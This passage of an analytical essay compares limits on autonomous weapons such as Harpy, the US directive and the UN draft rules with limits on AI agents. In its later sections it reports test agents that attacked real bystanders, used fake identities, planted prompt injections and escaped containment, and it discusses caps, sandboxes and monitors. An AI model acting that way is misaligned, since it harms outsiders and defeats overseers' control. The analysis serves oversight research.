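The commander sets these limits, so one who intends to search a whole province for nine hours can satisfy the rule with a weapon that does so. A weapon like Harpy cannot contact an operator, so when it reaches a limit, it can comply only by stopping. The 2012 text said that tests and training would "ensure" compliance. The 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence", which is more realistic because no number of tests can ensure compliance. The directive also explains that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean minimizing risk "by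 never engaging targets".

The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. Because cyberspace capabilities are excluded, a program that spread through an enemy's network and selected which computers to disable would not need a senior review under this rule, even if no one supervised it. The 2023 version also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover an AI agent that deletes unused accounts.

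Targeting software is a harder case. CSIS argues that the definition turns on selecting and engaging targets, so it should cover any software that does this, whether it runs inside a munition or commands a hundred drones from a server. Otherwise officials might review each drone and find it semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the targets it receives, while nobody reviews the software that supplies them. The proposal is broad. It would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to destruction, which could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. But it addresses a real gap, because when a drone attacks targets chosen by software, no operator has selected them.

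### Are tactics enough to justify an exemption?

Just Security writes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly find and track targets on its own and coordinate with other drones in a swarm, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

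The 2023 text partly meets this objection by requiring senior approval for a weapon with an intended autonomous mode, even if crews normally leave that mode switched off. This helps only when the weapon has a separate autonomous mode. A lock-on-after-launch missile searches the same way whether or not the crew has chosen a target, so the basket clause depends on tactics alone.

Tactics are easier to change than hardware. A commander who is losing can allow older position reports or a wider search that same afternoon, and the missile will work as before. The seeker cannot detect that the crew has broken the rule, and an outsider cannot tell which tactics the crew followed by examining the missile or even its wreckage. The classification stage has a problem too. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive set up, advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but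 only if a service or agency asks, and a service that wants to avoid a long review has some reason not to.

The defence is that military tactics are binding, so a crew that fires its missile into an empty valley in the hope that it finds a target is disobeying an order. The directive requires the services to write tactics down, train operators in them, certify that training and review it periodically. Acquisition officials must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders must use each weapon in line with its testing, training and approval, and need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

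Tactics also seem hard to replace. What lies in the basket depends on the road, the time of day and the age of the report, and an engineer cannot build any of those into a seeker. If every missile that locks on after launch counted as autonomous, many ordinary air-to-air and anti-ship missiles would have to go through the senior review, and the officials would probably approve them because of the tactics for using them.

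The defence is sound, but it shows only that the rules exist. More useful evidence would be how often the basket contained only selected targets in exercises where other vehicles were present and crews were short of time. The directive does not require the services to publish that figure. A crew that follows its training perfectly can still miss the standard if the training was wrong. A fixed limit, such as a maximum age for the target's position, would be easier to check afterwards than a duty to maximise a probability. Software in the launcher could block firing once the limit had passed.

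### The update ordered in 2026

The rule changed only modestly from 2012 to 2023. Breaking Defense noted that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change". In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update.

By then the definitions had become part of a public dispute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against uses of its models including fully autonomous weapons. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. If the term means what the directive calls autonomous, whether such a safeguard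 covers a missile can depend on its crew's tactics, which a software supplier cannot observe.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. CSIS calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 version already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years. The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command and keeps pace with AI, but it contains no instruction about the basket clause, target groups or the senior review.

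That left many questions open. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would keep adversaries from manipulating these weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, and what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American troops. Both questions apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, because a decoy can draw either kind away from its target.

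By early December, three months after the deadline, no published replacement had been found. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a replacement without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems, which should begin operating by October 2027. The article does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the article is about the command.

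The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text, but it is unclear whether it is still in force. A replacement could change a great deal even if it kept both definitions word for word. For example, if it let each service approve its own autonomous weapons, a service would gain much less by calling a missile semi-autonomous and could field an autonomous one much more easily.

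## Limits proposed for all states, and whether old weapons are a precedent

The US directive binds only American forces. For 12 years, states have discussed rules for all countries under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Many states want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States, among others, say existing law is enough. Weapons like Harpy have been in service for a long time, which can look like evidence for their view.

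### The Red Cross position

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. For the rest it wants a combination of limits. The list in ICRC (2022), which dates from 2021, covers:

- the type of target, for example only objects that are military "by nature"
- the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can judge a specific attack
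- the situation, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects
- human supervision, with the power to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time

A warship or a military radar is military by nature, whereas a bus is a lawful target only in some circumstances, such as while an army is using it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon programmed earlier would still treat it as a target. Under the ICRC's limit, operators could still attack a bus full of fighters if the law allowed it, but they could not release a weapon to search for one. The limit would also rule out such searches for the pickups that insurgents drove in Iraq, or for propane tanks at petrol stations.

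The limits on time and area follow from a legal argument in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, nobody makes a further decision about its target, so the ICRC argues that each attack begins at activation. The commander must therefore judge every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. If a Harpy NG will circle over a coast for seven hours, this includes a possible strike on the radar of a ship that is still in port when the weapon is activated. The commander can make this judgement only if the limits leave few possible outcomes.

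The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. If an attack began only when the weapon picked a target, a commander could claim there was nothing to assess at launch. The duty to judge the attack would then arise when no person was involved.

### How much of this armed forces already do

The ICRC drew partly on weapons already in service. Its report of an expert meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), includes presentations on missile defences, systems that shoot down rockets and shells, and sensor-fuzed munitions. In 2020 the ICRC published a joint study with SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Boulanin and Verbruggen's work. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the study called for combining three types of control, one of which covers how a weapon is used, including its type of target.

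According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons generally only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with measures such as barriers. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time.

Three of the ICRC's limits, those on targets, situations and supervision, closely match this practice. But the paper gives no count of weapons or missions, and its examples of supervised systems are defensive, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. If most autonomous weapons in service are of this kind, people could supervise "almost all" of them even if nobody supervises the ones that search for targets.

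Harpy fits the practice only in part. It attacks radars, many of which are military by nature, but the weapon moves, and nobody can intervene after launch. Since the ICRC asks for a "combination" of limits, a state could argue that a very small area and a short flight make up for the lack of supervision. It could hardly argue this for a nine-hour flight.

The proposed ban on targeting people is based much less on experience with these supervised systems. The ICRC bases it on legal protections for civilians and for wounded or surrendering soldiers, and on experience with anti-personnel mines.

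### The UN draft, clause by clause

A group of government experts within the CCW worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The table compares the ICRC's limits with the 18 December 2025 version of that draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025).

| | ICRC position | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only objects military by nature, and never people | Only "military objects", but no explicit ban on targeting people |
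| Time | Limited duration | Limited duration |
| Place | Limited area, without civilians | Defined perimeter, which may contain civilians |
| Number of attacks | Limited scale | Limited number of engagements |
| Self-destruction | Not on the list | One way to meet the rule on stopping |
| Operator intervention | Supervision, with timely intervention | Timely deactivation, but self-destruction is enough |

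Both columns call for a time limit, but neither sets a maximum, so a commander could comply by authorising a nine-hour search. The CCW's own protocol on mines is much stricter because it sets deadlines in days. The US directive also specifies what a weapon must do when it reaches a limit, while the UN draft does not.

Under the draft's provision on stopping an attack, states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" means that a weapon could comply even if its operator had no power to abort, as a Harpy that destroys itself at the end of its flight would. The cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation for the weapons it exempts.

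Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If the tanks a drone was sent to attack had scattered, the drone could not widen its search on its own. This clause would still let it search the whole district if its commander had allowed that from the start. States "should" take all these measures, but they are not required to.

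The clause limiting targets to "military objects" was gone by July 2026. Read literally, it would have excluded people as well as buses, because a soldier is not an object. The ICRC asked states to restore the limit as "military objectives by nature" and to add a ban on weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements among the points to keep. It also lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

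The group also had to settle which weapons its text covers. On 4 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the latest wording, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a system is covered depends on what it "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The text covers a weapon that picks objects from a class of targets. The chair distinguished a class from a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves.

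This resembles the American distinction between a tank formation and a model of tank, but the US directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous partly because of how its crew intends to use it. The UN wording is unclear about a missile that could search a valley for any tank but is fired at a formation its crew has already found. If only the missile's capability matters, the UN text covers it. If the crew's choice of a formation also matters, the text may not cover this use.

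### Deletions on the last day

The group adopted its final report by consensus that evening, after further changes. The Xinhua news agency reports, citing a Washington Post investigation, that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed on the last day. These included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of the human review requirement, but it relies on the same investigation.

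According to Xinhua, this happened in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria partly confirmed the account a week later at a preparatory meeting. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but did not name the delegations.

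Xinhua's list of deletions does not include the limits on time, area or number of attacks, but the list is incomplete. The Washington Post found that several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the 2023 US directive. The United States may therefore have objected less to the safeguards than to having them in an international text. It was also rewriting the directive at the time and may not have wanted to commit to the old version.

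The final report is weaker than the July draft, but supporters of a treaty still preferred it to nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control. These states read the text so differently that their consensus is weak evidence that they have accepted any particular limit.

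### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's 128 states parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. The conference was due to end on Friday the 20th but ran into the early hours of Saturday.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Since the CCW decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations.

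The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will choose between the two only when the drafting is finished.

Earlier proposals had gone further. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee, proposed 15 days in each of the two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The final mandate kept Schialer's end date but dropped the commitment to a binding protocol.

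*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The result is a small step forward. The group has moved from listing "elements of an instrument" to drafting one, but the instrument's legal status remains open, and any state that objects to a treaty in November 2026 can object again in 2028.

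### Does long use show that existing law is enough?

Reuters (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they think existing laws suffice. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The record of older weapons, which Russia did not cite, is the obvious evidence for testing its position.

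The best support comes from the San Remo Manual on naval warfare, which considered special rules for over-the-horizon missiles and rejected them. That is stronger evidence than if it had not addressed the question. But the manual does not bind states, and an enemy warship in open water is about the easiest lawful target for a weapon to search for.

Governments have mostly been silent about weapons of this kind on land. Even the long dispute over Israel's sale of Harpy to China was apparently not about how the weapon picks targets. Governments may have accepted these weapons, or they may have had little to react to. Nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous Harpy attack, and the RAF did not use Brimstone's radar-only salvo in combat until 2011. Lawyers treat a state's silence as acceptance of a practice only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.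 A government that doesn't know whether an operator approved a strike is not in a position to react.

Secrecy has a similar effect, since other states can't tell which weapons the Pentagon has approved or under what conditions.

The argument from long use also holds only if we exclude mines. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and armies have used them far more freely than any of the missiles. General law did not prevent the harm mines caused, so states wrote special treaties. A defender of existing law can fairly reply that a mine stays dangerous far longer than a missile. But that implies missiles were acceptable partly because they are dangerous only for a short time, and existing law sets no time limit for missiles.

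### Has practice lowered the standard of human control?

Bode and Watts read the same history much more critically. They argue that armed forces reduced the operator's role with each new weapon they fielded, without an open debate about how much control people should keep. What operators did in practice then became the standard of acceptable control. If they are right, decades of use show only how much that standard has been lowered.

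Some of the evidence is consistent with this. The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, so practice largely determines what the phrase means. There was also little open debate on the last day of the Geneva talks.

But Harop's camera, Brimstone's laser and the data link on LOCAAS all increased human control, at least as an option. Commanders' incentives may have changed since then, because jamming in Ukraine gives them a reason, absent in Iraq, to do without the operator.

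The United States published its directive in 2012, and states have argued about these weapons in Geneva for years, so it is also too strong to say that there was no open debate. But how crews use particular weapons remains hidden. To show that the standard has fallen, researchers would need to compare the 1990s with today on how long operators had to decide, what they could see and how often they called off attacks. Armed forces hold those records. Without them, Bode and Watts can plausibly explain how control could erode but cannot measure how far it has eroded.

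### Did older weapons cause little concern because of how forces used them?

Older systems may instead have been tolerable because forces used them against distinctive military targets, in places with few civilians and usually with an operator watching. This explanation fits the joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI, which treated the way forces use a weapon as one source of human control.

If the explanation is right, concern should rise when those conditions change, even if the weapon stays the same. That happened with Brimstone, whose radar-only mode was a problem against pickups in Iraq but acceptable to the RAF against armoured vehicles in Libya. The CBU-105 drew most criticism after the Saudi-led coalition used it near villages in Yemen, although failed warheads were also a reason.

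This explanation accounts for more cases than the other two, but it does not fit all of them. People were supervising the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so supervision alone did not make those weapons safe. Harpy has no operator after launch, yet it caused little public concern, perhaps because of its targets or because so little is known about its use.

It also narrows the precedent that old weapons set. If they were acceptable only under certain conditions, approval of the weapon does not carry over to other conditions. The ICRC warns that current trends are eroding these limits, as developers build swarms and offensive loitering munitions and broaden the range of targets. Russia could answer that armed forces adopted the conditions voluntarily and can be trusted to do so again. The mines and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia are evidence against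 relying on voluntary restraint.

### Why a radar is a poor precedent for a person

Even fully accepting Harpy would not commit a state to accepting a weapon that searches for people. A sensor can identify a missile-guidance radar by its signal, and the radar is still a military radar an hour later, but a person's legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it may look similar to a sensor, though the law protects only the first. Whether a civilian taking weapons from a base is a thief or is helping the enemy depends on intent, which no sensor measures.

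This problem is worse when many weapons are used together. If a commander releases a swarm that cannot recognise surrender, the swarm may keep attacking until nobody is left alive. The ICRC argues that this could amount to denying quarter, which the law forbids.

The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people isn't completely clear, because a tank has a crew, who may be wounded or trying to surrender when a missile's seeker finds it. The usual defence is that the tank remains a military objective, so the attacker need not judge each person inside. That defence doesn't apply when the target profile describes a human being.

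The closest precedent for a weapon that targets people is the anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned, although recent withdrawals from the ban have weakened that precedent. Bode and Watts found 14 loitering munitions with anti-personnel warheads, which would be more like a mine than a Harpy if they chose their own targets.

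## Limiting what an AI agent may act on, where and how often

Planners set a Harpy's limits before launch because nobody can correct it afterwards. A company that leaves an AI agent running overnight similarly has to decide in advance what the agent may act on, which systems it may reach and how much it may do before someone checks the results.

### Targets, areas and numbers in software

A munition can do only one thing to its target, so its target profile only has to describe an object. An agent with access to a customer's account might read, edit, suspend or delete it, so the agent's limits have to cover actions as well as objects.

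*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives an example of such limits for an agent that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may test any address under the client's domain, but it may send only two types of request (GET and HEAD, which ask a server for information) and make at most 10,000 requests. It may not access local files or start other programs, and may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

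Even limits this specific need interpretation. The paper's monitor checks identifiers such as network addresses and ports, so software must first translate the client's domain into them. Because several companies' websites can share one address, checking only the address could let through a request to the wrong company. The address is only indirect evidence that a request is going to the client, much as a hot engine in a metal body is only indirect evidence of an army truck.

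*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls everything an agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with its "action space". This is the closest equivalent to a weapon's search area. Developers can shrink the action space with a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks some or all outside connections.

A missile with one warhead can attack only once, but an agent can keep acting, so it needs an explicit limit. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Developers score each action from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo, such as transmitting permission to release a weapon). Once the agent has used up its budget, a person has to authorise it to continue.

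| Limit on a weapon | Limit on an agent | Basis for the agent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Permitted objects and actions | *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* |
| Search area | Tools, permissions and reachable systems | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
| Specific target group | A list of accounts that a person has picked | Inference from the US directive |
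| Single warhead | A cap on requests or on irreversible effects | *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* and *The Controllability Trap* |

The comparison with weapons in each row is an inference. It is closest for the specific target group. A company whose staff pick 300 suspicious accounts for the agent to check has delegated much less than one that lets it search the whole customer database, even if the software is identical.

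### An overnight search for fraudulent accounts

Suppose a company has an agent examine every account overnight and close the fraudulent ones. The agent misjudges 0.1 percent of the 200,000 legitimate accounts, so it wrongly closes 200. It also recognises 90 percent of the 400 fraudulent accounts and closes those 360. More than a third of its 560 closures are therefore wrong, even though it misjudged only one in a thousand legitimate accounts.

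A munition that inspected as many objects with the same error rate would very probably attack a false target too, but only once, because the attack uses up its warhead. An agent can keep acting after its first mistake, so limiting the damage requires a rule that caps the number of actions it can take.

The right cap depends on the problem it is meant to solve. The table also covers nights when a faulty software update raises the error rate from 0.1 to 2 percent. It assumes the agent comes across accounts in random order.

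| Cap on closures | Wrong closures, ordinary night | Wrong closures, faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4,000 |
| 600 | 200 | about 550 |
| 50 | about 18 | about 46 |

A cap of 600 never restricts the agent on an ordinary night, but it prevents most of the damage from the faulty update. A cap of 50 also limits ordinary errors, but it leaves open more than 300 fraudulent accounts that the agent would otherwise have closed. Commanders face the same trade-off when they shrink a search area or tighten a seeker's settings.

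A cap works much better if somebody checks the results when the agent reaches it. On the ordinary night, an employee who examines ten randomly chosen closures has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that was wrong, if the employee can recognise it. The company can then correct the fault before the agent closes another 50 accounts. The wrong closures probably have something in common, such as the customer being abroad at the time, so finding one may help to find the rest.

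Reviewing 560 account closures at three minutes each takes 28 hours, while reviewing 50 takes two and a half. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats time, money and risk as three budgets that limit an agent's autonomy. It suggests choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting its computing cost, its expected losses from failure and the human attention it needs, each with a weight that the organisation sets.

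With invented dollar amounts added, that calculation favours actions the company can reverse. If closing a fraudulent account saves $100 and wrongly closing a customer's account costs $200, the company loses $4,000 on the ordinary night. If the agent only suspends accounts, and a wrong suspension costs $20, the company gains $32,000. Paying people $30 an hour to review every suspension would cost only $840 of that gain. An irreversibility budget would also favour reversible actions. If a suspension scores 0.1 and a permanent deletion scores 1, a budget of 20 allows 200 suspensions or 20 deletions.

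The scores can mislead, though. Suspending an account is reversible only if somebody restores it in time, because a customer who can't pay the rent that morning may suffer a loss that restoring the account later doesn't repair.

A cap meant to protect customers should count the people affected. If the agent closes one corporate account that 3,000 employees use, software that counts commands will record a single action. The dispute over whether the CBU-105 carries ten submunitions or 40 was similarly about what to count. The cap should also apply to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with a cap of 50 each can close 500 accounts.

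### Permissions that do not depend on the agent

Developers can put a limit in the agent's instructions, which the model may not follow, or in software that the agent can't change. For example, a database that refuses deletion commands from the agent's login prevents the agent from deleting accounts even if the model ignores an instruction not to.

For the account-closing agent, the second approach would involve four kinds of control:

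- **Tools.** Developers supply a function that suspends an account, and none that deletes one.
- **Credentials.** The agent gets its own login, which the database accepts only for the records and actions the job needs.
- **Network access.** A filter between the agent and the internet passes connections to listed addresses and blocks the rest.
- **Spending.** The company's AI provider or bank refuses further charges once the agent has spent a set amount.

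Coding agents had several of these controls by 2025. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users could write rules that allowed a command, blocked it or made the agent ask first, and they could limit the number of turns an unattended agent took. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex had no internet access by default while it worked. Users who switched access on could restrict it to listed domains and to requests that only fetch information.

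A spending limit is a poor substitute for a cap on actions. If each closure costs half a cent in computing, a $10 budget allows 2,000 closures. The limit protects the company's money, but the harm from closures falls mostly on customers.

An AI agent has an advantage over a weapon like Harpy because its limits can be enforced from outside, while Harpy has to enforce its own. A separate filter can keep blocking connections when the agent goes wrong, and staff can tighten it while the agent is running, but somebody still has to decide what the filter should block.

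### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

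AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they were not breaking out of their sandbox when they went online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training.

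In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog, explains that the agent had searched the internet for keywords related to the exercise and apparently mistook the project for part of it. In weapons terms, the project was a false target that matched a very loose profile.

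The agent's actions reached several people besides the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned that the code contained malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit him. A member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment as a precaution, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

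AISI's staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days. AISI attributes it partly to a hard task and to a faulty prompt, which in some runs wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed within the permitted scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the activity, because some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed.

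A cap on the total number of actions would probably have done little. Nineteen is far fewer than the number of steps an agent takes in a long run, and a single accepted code change could have spread malware to anyone who installed the project. A rule against posting anything on outside websites would have addressed the problem much more directly, if software enforced it.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design, and was resuming most of the paused tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

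### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated characters. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by recreating the point just before the agent submitted its code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied responses to its actions.

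The edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. After about four edits, most of its answers to direct questions stated that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack when it resumed the task.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs, or 12 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Operators would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might have more effect, but this result is a strong reason not to rely on an instruction alone. It also suggests that operators should state what an agent must not do, since telling it the facts that make an action wrong may not be enough to stop it.

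Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used "motivated reasoning", because its mistaken arguments all supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. For example, in 90 percent of its answers about the maintainer, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers did not have details of the model's training, so their explanation of the cause is tentative.

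They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in between zero and 8 percent. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to identify the exercises as tests of their conduct, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

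When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The reasoning of newer Anthropic models mostly cited scope or harm. A blocked connection is therefore likely to limit a model like Mythos 5 more dependably than its judgement would. Removing obstacles to make such an agent more useful could also make attacks more frequent.

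### How a network differs from a patch of ground

Halving the area a missile searches roughly halves the number of false targets if they are spread evenly, and the missile has to fly to the next valley to reach anything there. Distance doesn't limit an agent with open internet access, which can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the same building. Removing half the sites on its permitted list may barely reduce what it can reach if the list still includes GitHub, which hosts millions of software projects. Limits on where an agent may act therefore need to be combined with limits on what it may do there, such as allowing it to download from GitHub but not to post.

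The boundary can fail in several ways. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes the causes of the year's incidents. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. Better containment would have helped with OpenAI's agents, but AISI had set its boundary in the wrong place. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

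The accidental connections resemble a false satellite signal. Anthropic explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. An agent that relies on this description can treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

Exclusion lists have the same weakness as exclusion zones. In fewer than one in 100 of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the list of forbidden targets did not mention real bystanders. Nobody writing such a list would have thought to name an unrelated programmer, but a list of permitted targets would have excluded him automatically.

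**An agent can use one permission to gain others**, whereas a missile cannot enlarge its search area by flying through it. An agent allowed to read a company's settings files might find a password there for the payment system, and an agent allowed to manage user accounts might be able to give itself more rights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines action space to cover whatever the agent can reach, so developers who check only the permissions they granted directly will underestimate it. Other agents can widen the space too. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so limits on each run did not contain the first run's effects.

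An agent can also choose means that nobody listed. Brimstone's planners may be wrong about which vehicle the missile will hit, but they know it will use a warhead. The people who set AISI's exercise expected attacks on a simulated network but got a campaign of deception against a volunteer. This weakens the case for relying on a commander's judgement before launch, since the commander can no longer foresee even the type of action the agent will take. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the same features that make AI agents useful to armed forces also leave human judgement with little effect. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify agents that plan and carry out several steps.

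Finally, text that an agent reads can redirect it. AISI describes prompt injections as hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 planted some for other people's agents to find. The nearest parallel is a decoy, which can make a missile hit the wrong ship, but an injected instruction can also change the agent's task. Text in a customer's profile could make an agent leave that account alone, close someone else's or start something unrelated. A cap of 50 and a login that cannot delete anything would still apply, because neither depends on how the model interprets what it reads.

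## Stopping an AI agent safely and approving it before release

The San Remo Manual requires a torpedo to sink or become harmless once it has completed its run, but an AI agent's run has no natural end. A Harpy NG runs out of fuel after about nine hours and has to come down, while an agent can continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Anyone who wants the agent to stop sooner has to arrange that in advance.

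Stopping an agent may not be enough. If it has set up an hourly task that copies customer data to an outside server, the task will keep running until someone deletes it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, points out that a halted agent leaves behind the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent. Other agents may also keep going after one is stopped. Perez reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

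For software, "harmless after a miss" has to mean that the agent has stopped, its access has ended, nothing it started is still running, and the systems it was changing still work. Each of the usual limits achieves only part of this.

| Limit on an agent | Nearest weapon equivalent | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of time or computing | Running out of fuel | Scheduled tasks and other agents |
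| Expiring credentials | Self-deactivation | Work that needs no new login |
| Automatic shutdown | Self-destruction | Anything the agent started on other machines |

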